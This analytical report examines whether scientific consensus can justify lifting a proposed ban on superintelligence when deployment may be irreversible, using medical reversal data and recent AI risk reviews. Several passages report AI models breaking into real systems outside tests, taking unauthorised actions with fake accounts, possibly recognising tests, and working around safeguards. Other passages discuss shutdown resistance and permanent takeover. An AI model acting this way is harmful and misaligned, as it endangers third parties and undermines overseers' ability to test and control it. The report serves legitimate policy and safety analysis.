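# Revisable scientific consensus and the irreversible deployment of superintelligence

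## The proposed condition for lifting a ban, and the difficulty it raises

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that substantially outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it, and a loose alliance of scientists, politicians and campaigners wants governments to ban it, at least for now. The alliance's best-known demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and strong public support.

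The first condition ties the end of the ban to what scientists agree on. Scientists revise what they agree on as evidence comes in, and normally that is a virtue. A decision to build a superintelligent system, or to set one to work, may not allow any revision. If the experts change their minds a year after the ban ends, they may be right and also too late. (Public opinion shifts as well, and a public that came to regret its support would be in the same position.)

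### Who signed, and what they signed

The signers are an unusually mixed group. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported that they included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, as did Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a former president of Ireland. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the weeks after the release, adds eight Nobel laureates, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

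More than 15,000 people signed the Statement on the first day, and almost 65,000 had signed within weeks. The Future of Life Institute's online list of open letters has since shown 134,015 signatures. Anyone can sign, so the count measures support for the demand but is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a group believe. The institute also released a US poll with the Statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. An advocacy group's own poll deserves some caution, but waiting for scientific agreement evidently appeals to people well beyond the field.

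### A condition instead of a calendar

Two and a half years earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* had asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It appeared in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released that model. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

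No major AI company paused. O'Brien notes that Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signer, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Six months was formally a minimum, but the Future of Life Institute treated it as a fixed term, as the title of its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) shows.

The two proposals differ most in what happens if nobody learns anything new. Under the 2023 pause, laboratories could resume work after six months whether or not the protocols existed. The 2025 ban would stay in place until scientists agreed that the danger was under control, so continued ignorance would prolong it. The ban is also narrower, since it would let companies build stronger systems that stop short of superintelligence, whereas the pause would have stopped work on anything stronger than a model already on the market.

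Russell has described the 2025 proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and sees it as simply requiring adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. This is a fair account of the proposal's structure, which resembles licensing in that the activity is forbidden until someone shows that it is safe. But a licensing system has an office that grants licences and a test for applicants, and one sentence in a petition provides neither. Supporters can answer that the sentence was never meant as a statute. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that the aim was to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government steps in.

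### Verdicts, consensus and dates

Superintelligence has more than one definition. The Statement's preamble defines it as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin writes "most cognitive tasks" in the press release for the Statement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill sponsored by Sanders and Casar, also covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A ban based on the bill's definition would apply much sooner. This report uses the preamble's definition.

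Development means designing and training a system. Deployment means letting a system act with real effects, including inside the organisation that built it. A company that uses a new model to write its software and run its experiments has deployed the model, even if no customer has seen it. The signers ask for a ban on development, which comes before deployment. If nobody may build a superintelligent system until the experts agree, the experts will have no such system to examine and must reach their agreement from theory and from experience with weaker systems.

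The relevant experts would be agreeing on a safety verdict, which is a judgement at a given date that a system or a way of building it is safe enough. Bengio sets a high standard in the comment that Hardin reproduces, saying that scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) or malicious use.

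A small change in wording alters what the experts would have to judge. Unions, religious bodies and the institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. Its text, on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the 2025 condition but requires a consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely, where the Statement has "will be done". An expert could accept that a safe method exists and still doubt that a hurried company would follow it. That expert would vote to lift the ban under the Declaration's wording but not under the Statement's.

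A scientific consensus is agreement among most of the relevant experts at a given date, based on the evidence they have then. Even an honest, careful and well-supported consensus can turn out to be mistaken when someone runs a better experiment or a rare failure occurs. A consensus on safety is overturned when later evidence leads the experts to withdraw their earlier verdict.

Consensus does not require unanimity. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute doubted that "full consensus on all the difficult issues is possible" among its own supporters. The 2025 signers ask only for broad consensus, and they do not specify how broad it must be or who must share it.

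### Four cases

Suppose experts agree that superintelligence is safe, the ban ends, and a company goes ahead. It then matters whether the experts were right and whether the step can be reversed. A step is irreversible if it cannot be undone, or if undoing it would involve so much loss or delay that it would defeat the purpose.

| | Reversible step | Irreversible step |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | The system behaves as the experts expected. Nothing needs repair. | The system behaves as the experts expected. Nothing needs repair, although the choice is gone. |
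| Verdict wrong | Harm begins, evidence accumulates, the experts withdraw the verdict and the operators stop the system. The loss is whatever happened in the meantime. | Harm begins and the experts may withdraw the verdict, but stopping the system is no longer possible or no longer helps. |

People mostly trust science as a guide to action because its mistakes can be corrected. People act on the best current view, evidence against it emerges, researchers notice and argue, the consensus shifts, and the practice changes. This process can be slow, and people can suffer in the meantime, but it limits the damage. It works only if there is time for the evidence to arrive and someone can still act on it.

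In the lower-right case, researchers may still notice the error, and the consensus may still change, perhaps quickly, but that change can't undo the deployment. This is the only one of the four cases that science's usual process of correction can't repair, and the difficulty with the condition for lifting the ban arises entirely from it.

The table also separates two disagreements that are often conflated in arguments about a ban. The rows concern how often experts are wrong about safety, and the columns concern whether a mistake with superintelligence could be corrected. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, with institutions adapting along the way, can accept that experts will often err and still see little need for a ban, because nearly all the errors would be repairable. Someone who expects a sudden and permanent loss of control can think the experts very reliable and still be frightened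 by the small chance that they are wrong.

Advocates of a ban argue that we would not get a second chance if superintelligence went wrong. Prince Harry wrote in a note accompanying his signature, "There is no second chance." Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, that the opportunity to avoid our own extinction will not come "a second time". If they are right, they have a strong reason to impose a ban and an equally strong reason to worry about lifting it, because a scientific consensus would make a disaster less likely but would not make it reversible.

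The table includes only verdicts of "safe". Experts can also make the opposite mistake and keep withholding approval from a method that would have worked. Governments can later lift the ban, but they cannot recover the years of delay, which critics of a ban consider a serious loss. The Statement's own preamble says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", though its signers expect those benefits from tools short of superintelligence.

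Later sections test three obvious remedies for the lower-right case. Governments could demand more certainty before an irreversible step than before an ordinary one. The 2023 letter contained an early version of this idea, since its signers wanted confidence to "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects", but the 2025 condition has no such sliding scale. A higher bar makes wrong verdicts rarer but does not repair those that still occur. Governments could instead grant permission in stages, requiring evidence from each step before allowing the next, in the hope that errors come to light while people can still turn back. Or they could revoke permission for a system after it has been deployed and stop it.

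### What "controllably" adds

The institute's newsletter quoted a first-day reaction to the Statement in which a speaker called "controllable" "the key word". It is also the key word in the condition for lifting the ban, though for a less obvious reason.

The Declaration requires that humans have the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems, and that operators be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. If people can override a system and switch it off, they can reverse the decision to deploy it, at least to the extent that switching it off undoes the harm. So experts who agree that superintelligence will be controllable are also predicting that its deployment will be reversible.

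A condition that requires control ensures that people can fix one kind of mistake, though at first it seems to ensure this for every kind. Suppose the experts are wrong about how the system will behave but right that operators can stop it. If the system does damage, the operators can shut it down, and people can correct the mistake in the ordinary way.

Now suppose the experts were wrong that operators could stop the system. Recovering from that mistake would require stopping the system, which the operators cannot do. A bank's guarantee of its own deposits has the same weakness, because the guarantee fails when the bank does.

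Some invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. The chance of the lower-right case, a wrong verdict and an irreversible step, is the chance that the verdict is wrong multiplied by the chance that the step is irreversible given a wrong verdict. Suppose the experts are wrong one time in twenty. If one deployment in five is irreversible, whether or not the experts are wrong, the result is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. But if four out of five wrong verdicts are wrong because control fails, which makes the step irreversible, the result is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, which is four times as high even though the experts are just as reliable.

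Nobody knows the true figures, and the two kinds of error may be less closely linked than this. Engineers might be able to establish control by separate means, with different evidence and different people, so that a misjudgement about behaviour would leave the off-switch intact. But the separation might not be complete. The Declaration would forbid designs that let a system "resist shutdown", so it seems to assume that a system could work against the switch as well as against its instructions. In that case, the behaviour the experts misjudged would itself disable the switch.

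Requiring control as well as safety still makes the condition stronger. A condition that required only safety would allow a system that nobody could stop, as long as the experts expected never to need to stop it. But the finding of control can't be relied on as a safeguard if the rest of the verdict is wrong, because it rests on the same experts and largely the same evidence. Of the three remedies, withdrawing permission afterwards is the most vulnerable to this problem. A regulator can revoke permission for a system if the experts were right that it could be controlled, but they were wrong about this for the systems in the lower-right cell.

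## How scientific verdicts on safety come to be overturned

Researchers have counted how often expert verdicts on medical treatments fail to last. Experts often amend these verdicts but rarely withdraw them, and these changes usually take years. Since 2025, AI companies and their outside reviewers have published enough verdicts with dates to give a first idea of how long verdicts on AI last. The reasons behind a verdict on AI can go out of date within months.

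### What makes experts change their minds

Safety verdicts are often overturned because someone finds data that the experts had not seen. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems outside the test. The AI agent it relied on for the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while collecting files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. The correction was small, but the company had held the evidence for about seven months without knowing it.

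Experts may also find that the argument for a verdict was weak, even if the data stay the same. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The models scored too high on the relevant tests for those tests to measure the limits of their abilities, so Anthropic had relied on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The conclusion of a weak argument may still be true, but anyone who accepted it because of that argument needs another reason to believe it.

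In other cases, a verdict is overturned because one of its premises was false. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, retroactively worsened an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) attributes this to an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous material. The earlier rating was based on the assumption that this safeguard had no such gap.

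A verdict can also fail because people use a system in conditions unlike those of the tests. Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. If better training explains the improvement, ordinary users should see it too, but if the models merely recognised the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they will do elsewhere.

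Finally, some harms are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. If a harm strikes each person with probability p, the chance that a trial of n people includes at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a harm that strikes one patient in 10,000 and a trial of 3,000 patients, that chance is about 26%, so the researchers will probably see no cases. By the time doctors have treated a million people, about 100 will have suffered it.

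The same arithmetic applies to AI. Three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and at that rate a test of 500 runs would have had about a 1% chance of containing one. (A single outside partner had built all the tests concerned, and had left the models connected to the internet by mistake, so the rate is no guide to how Claude behaves in general.)

### Counted revisions in medicine

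The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives something close to a safety verdict when it approves a new drug for the US market. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains that the agency has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials before approval.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety alerts. Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one of these events, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

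The review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older count, limited to boxed warnings and withdrawals, which estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years of the drug's introduction.

Faster verdicts seem to need more correction. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 by a fast route that accepts earlier or less direct evidence of benefit. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 32% in Downing and colleagues' study, because it includes routine additions to label warnings. Only six drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety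 reasons. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* offers a more direct comparison, reporting that drugs approved by accelerated routes are 3.5 times as likely as others to receive a later boxed warning.

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 45 studies that had each been cited more than 1,000 times and had reported that a treatment worked. Later and better studies contradicted seven of them (16%), found a weaker effect for another seven, and confirmed 20. Nobody had seriously tested the remaining 11. Five of the six non-randomised studies were contradicted or followed by findings of a weaker effect, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials.

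*Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) is a more recent and more reassuring check. It examined 89 studies with more than 2,000 citations each and found usable replications for only 24. In 20 of those 24 cases, the replication agreed with the original.

A medical reversal occurs when a trial shows that an established practice is no better than doing less, or than the practice it replaced. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) confirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive. Some of the same researchers later widened the search to three leading journals and identified 396 reversals among more than 3,000 trials, or about 13% (Herrera-Perez,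 Haslam and colleagues, 2019, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*).

The reversal rate depends heavily on which trials are counted. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals in 1,542 randomised trials, or 4%. But only 495 of those trials tested an established practice, and the reversals make up 13% of that group. The second figure is more relevant here because a safety consensus on AI would also be an established view that somebody then tests.

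### What these rates can tell us about AI

Strictly speaking, very few of the changes in the drug studies overturned a verdict. The FDA mostly kept its original judgement and added a warning about who should avoid the drug or what doctors should watch for. Critics of a ban can fairly say that about two-thirds of new drugs went a decade or so without even a new warning. The reversal studies look worse, but they mostly concern whether treatments work, and a treatment can fail to work without being dangerous.

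The counts also depend on how hard people looked for errors. Errors that nobody investigates aren't counted, which makes the reversal rates too low. But researchers may prefer to test practices they already doubt, which would make the rates too high. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

None of these percentages can be used as the chance that a safety verdict on superintelligence is wrong. Drug regulators have decades of practice with thousands of earlier drugs, and they test each new one on humans. Experts judging the first superintelligent system would have no earlier case to learn from. But engineers can run identical copies of a system millions of times and can examine its internal workings in a way that no doctor can examine a patient.

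Medicine's record is more useful for judging which verdicts deserve suspicion. Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) argues that findings are less reliable in fields with small studies, flexible methods and strong financial interests. Some of these conditions apply to AI safety assessment today. The company that sells a model usually writes the main report on its risks, and outside reviewers work on the company's terms. When METR reviewed one part of Anthropic's August 2026 report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

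There is therefore little reason to expect verdicts on superintelligence to last longer than verdicts on drugs. If the first warning about a system took four years to arrive, its developers would, at the present pace of AI, already have replaced that system many times.

### How quickly verdicts on AI age

Anthropic has assessed the risk from misaligned models several times. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. In August 2026, less than a year later and before any catastrophe had occurred, the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

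The August rating covered models up to 15 July. More than three months after that date, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

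The reason a model is rated safe matters more than the rating itself. A model may be safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm, because its training has left it with no tendency to do so, or because people would catch it in time. The first reason weakens with each more capable model, even if nobody has made a mistake, and it doesn't apply to superintelligence at all. So the reviewers' agreement about the July models gives almost no support to a similar verdict on a superintelligent one.

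Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem, listing among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Its verdict rests partly on the claim that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the present ones. That experience is reasonable evidence about a slightly better model, but it becomes weaker as the gap between the old models and the new one grows.

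A second METR review suggests how late a warning can come. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic had told the public AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

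Hacking tests show how quickly AI models' lack of ability can stop being a reason to think them safe. The UK AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to see whether a model can break in without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute wanted a harder range, Zero Energy, to be a realistic business network with sound security. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the designers did not plant a way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the range and that the institute expected it to hold for some time.

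The table's results for The Last Ones come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and those for Zero Energy come from Faisal.

| Model | Range | Complete break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
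| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. An expert who said in April that no model could break into a hardened network unaided would have had good evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure would have seemed to confirm the claim, but by December it was false, at least in simulation.

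Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be a harder target. But these conditions do not explain the jump from one model to the next, and Irregular, a separate evaluator, also found a large one. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra on hard challenges, and from 14% to 63% on easy ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so there is still some room for improvement.

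Verdicts about defences become outdated along with verdicts about models. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Learning from what happens afterwards

Drug regulators expect to be partly wrong and plan for it. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that the FDA required further work after approval for 97 (88%) of the 110 new drugs and biologics it approved between 2009 and 2012. Trials before approval settle whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Doctors and regulators then learn about its remaining risks from the people who take it, and in the worst cases the drug leaves the market.

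A mistaken verdict on a drug's safety can be corrected because even a very harmful drug injures only some of its users. The doctors who report the injuries, the statisticians who notice a pattern and the officials who act on it can all still do their jobs. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence fear that a superintelligent system could kill or take power from the people who would correct the mistake. Nobody might then be able to act on the evidence that the verdict was wrong, even if that evidence were overwhelming.

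The medical record contains no example of a mistake that ended the process of correction, and could not contain one, because somebody had to survive each error to count it. A long run of corrected mistakes is good evidence that people can correct mistakes of that kind, but it provides little evidence about a mistake that would end the process.

Reviewers of AI models already rely on evidence gathered after release. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR added in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that its confidence came partly from the model's weeks in public use without a major incident. Relying on those weeks was sensible for Opus 4.6, but it would not help with the first superintelligent system, because nobody could collect such evidence without first taking the risk it was supposed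 to rule out.

People who expect AI to develop gradually can reply that smaller failures will probably come before serious ones. The Mythos 5 episode supports them to some extent. The model did something alarming in a test and affected real people, but the testers noticed, published a report and stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. Everyone involved could still learn from it. If smaller failures keep coming first, each generation of systems will reveal problems while they can still be fixed, and much of the medical experience will apply after all.

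But the gradual view depends on small failures resembling the large one. A model too weak to take control cannot show what it would do if it could, and one that recognises a test may not show it there either. The gradual view may well be right about most kinds of harm, but it is weakest for deliberate resistance by a capable system, where correction matters most.

### Whether agreement can come in time

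Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, does not expect anyone to resolve the basic disputes about AI "until it's too late to change course" (Irving, 2026). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, he puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, a deliberately rough figure that reflects how many of these disputes remain open. He thinks that human actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and concludes that governments should act under uncertainty and pause AI development now.

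This argument can support starting a ban without a consensus, but it creates a problem if ending the ban requires a consensus on safety. If the main disputes stay open until the last moment, an honest consensus can't form beforehand, and the ban would continue indefinitely. Any consensus that did form early would be suspect, because the experts would have reached it without settling the most important questions.

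*Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) is more hopeful, although it begins from a similar worry. Science is slow by design, because its rules exclude evidence that a careful individual might reasonably use. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, but anything like a scientific consensus took perhaps eighty years to emerge. Research on AI has trouble keeping up with the technology even on small questions. In a randomised trial, METR found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to test late-2025 tools, the design failed because programmers were so unwilling to work without AI that they left the study or changed which tasks they brought to it.

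Still, Cotra thinks a usable consensus is possible. Researchers no longer have to argue about imaginary systems, since there are thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. With each new model, more researchers also take catastrophic risks seriously, so consensus could be "dragged along at the speed of AI", in Cotra's phrase.

Cotra is probably right that rapid progress can speed up agreement that the risks are real enough to justify serious technical standards. Examples can establish that fairly quickly. A consensus that superintelligence will be safe is harder to reach, because experts would have to rule out failures that nobody has yet seen. METR's reviewers could agree that the risk from one set of models was low and still find the case for ruling out misalignment far from adequate. Faster progress would also make the evidence for safety go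 out of date sooner.

Secrecy slows both kinds. A separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even those who saw that evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other scientists have to take the conclusions largely on trust, but a broad consensus would require many more of them to be able to check the evidence.

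## What about a superintelligence could not be undone

People can correct a wrong safety verdict only if they can still reverse the step it led to. The arrival of superintelligence, which advocates of a ban tend to treat as a single step, would bring several separate changes. Some would be much harder to reverse than others, and a few have already begun with weaker systems.

### Meanings of "irreversible"

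Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. In laws that single out irreversible harm, "irreversible" must mean something narrower, and Sunstein finds more than one such meaning.

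In the strictest sense, a loss is irreversible if no amount of spending can restore what is gone, as with a person's death. In a looser sense, it is irreversible if restoration would cost too much or take too long. Sunstein sees a continuum, since people can often return developed land to its earlier state at considerable expense, and can even restore lost forests. For a decision about superintelligence, the distinction may not matter, because a repair that takes fifty years would come too late if the harm were complete within a year.

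A loss can also be irreversible because nothing could make up for it. Engineers can replace a wild river with an artificial channel, but people who valued the river for its origins and history have still lost it. Sunstein adds that this does not make the river infinitely valuable, since people trade such things off against others all the time.

Permanence alone does not make a harm serious (losing a wisdom tooth is permanent), and both deploying a superintelligence and banning it can cause permanent losses. If a ban delays a cure, the deaths of patients waiting for it are permanent, even though governments can later lift the ban. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues for extra precautions where a harm may be permanent.

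### Published model weights

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model behaves. Some developers post the weights online for anyone to download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run, copy or retrain the model without asking the developer.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Until then, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model by closing its own service. Once outsiders had downloaded the weights, it no longer could, because nobody can find and delete every private copy. Publishing a model's weights is one of the least reversible acts in present-day AI.

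Before releasing the model, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training data as a precaution, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%. If experts later decide that 81% was too high, Moonshot can publish a weaker model but cannot recall this one. Other people can also train their own copies on the missing material.

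No one can undo the release of a model's weights, though people can reduce the harm that follows. Software companies can fix the flaws the model could exploit, and a large model is of little use to someone without the chips to run it. Supporters of open weights see this permanence as an advantage because no company or government can later take the model away from its users.

These remedies would be much weaker against a superintelligent model, because the defenders would have to keep out something better at the work than they are. Even if the developer never intended to publish the weights, a thief who copied them would end the chance to reverse the deployment just as surely as publication would.

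### Methods that others have learned

A company can delete a model, but its staff and competitors still know how to make another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A developer could therefore keep a method for building a dangerous system to itself for only a short time at best.

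Nobody can make people forget a method, but governments can restrict the equipment it requires. The draft agreement bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It also forbids keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in training, so 16 of them running at half capacity would need about four years to reach the limit. If researchers then found a method ten times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than five months. Restrictions on hardware protect less as methods improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research.

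How long the methods could still be kept from use depends on how scarce the chips are and how efficient the methods become. An early halt could prevent their use even if many people still knew them, but one that came after a large gain in efficiency might have to cover ordinary computers.

### Economic dependence

Economic dependence on AI remains reversible, but reversing it becomes more expensive each year. A firm that gives a task to AI stops training people to do it. It then reorganises other work around the system, and its suppliers and customers do the same. Nobody decides when the arrangement becomes permanent. Already, as Cotra described, some programmers have left a METR study rather than work without AI.

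There is a close parallel in environmental law. Sunstein describes a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeal judge, about agencies that start building before they have studied the environmental effects. Breyer thought officials were less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they had just begun, so the harm came from committing to a project before they had the facts. A government that runs its tax office and hospitals on a superintelligent system would be in a similar position if the experts withdrew their verdict. It could still shut the system down, but people might die as a result.

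The period in which deployment can still be undone probably lasts for years, and people can extend it by retaining trained staff and maintaining older software and manual procedures. This costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, so competing firms have a reason to stop doing it.

### Lasting concentration of power

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether a group with advanced AI could make its values or its rule last more or less forever. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It defines lock-in as an event in which an important feature of the long-run future is open before a certain time and much more settled after it.

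They first explain why past regimes fell: foreign armies invaded, leaders grew old and died, new technologies favoured new values, and soldiers or officials rebelled. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. AGI could weaken all of these causes. AI soldiers and officials with the right goals would not age or rebel. A government that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and it could watch everyone closely enough to stop a rival from forming.

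Such a government would also have to preserve its founders' aims. Unlike a constitution, a stored AI mind that had learned those aims in detail could answer questions the founders never considered. Copying would protect it from accidental damage. If each copy of a piece of data independently had a 1% chance of corruption in a given period, a majority vote among three copies would have about a 1 in 3,400 chance of being wrong, and a vote among five about 1 in 100,000. To stop its systems' aims from drifting as they learned, the government could restart an original copy for important decisions.

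Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue its aims for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up. They argue that this is feasible but do not say that it is likely. Their least certain assumption is that developers could give AI systems reliable aims and keep those aims stable. They expect that misaligned AI might rule instead if developers never learn to do this and keep building stronger systems.

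The chance to reverse course may be lost in stages. A ruling group could first secure its power for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for centuries. As long as the group needs human soldiers and officials, they could bring it down by refusing to cooperate. Once machines do that work, change would have to come from the rulers themselves or from the few people they still answer to. Some lock-in might be welcome, for example if it protected basic rights and left everything else to democratic votes.

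This danger affects the Statement's condition in two ways. First, *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI of roughly human level, so a ban limited to superintelligence might not prevent it. Second, the experts could be right that the system is controllable and does exactly what its operators want, and those operators could still end up ruling permanently. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the physicist Michael Nielsen raised a similar worry. His main objection to the book was that even a compliant superintelligence would be extremely destabilising at best.

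### Loss of human control, and extinction

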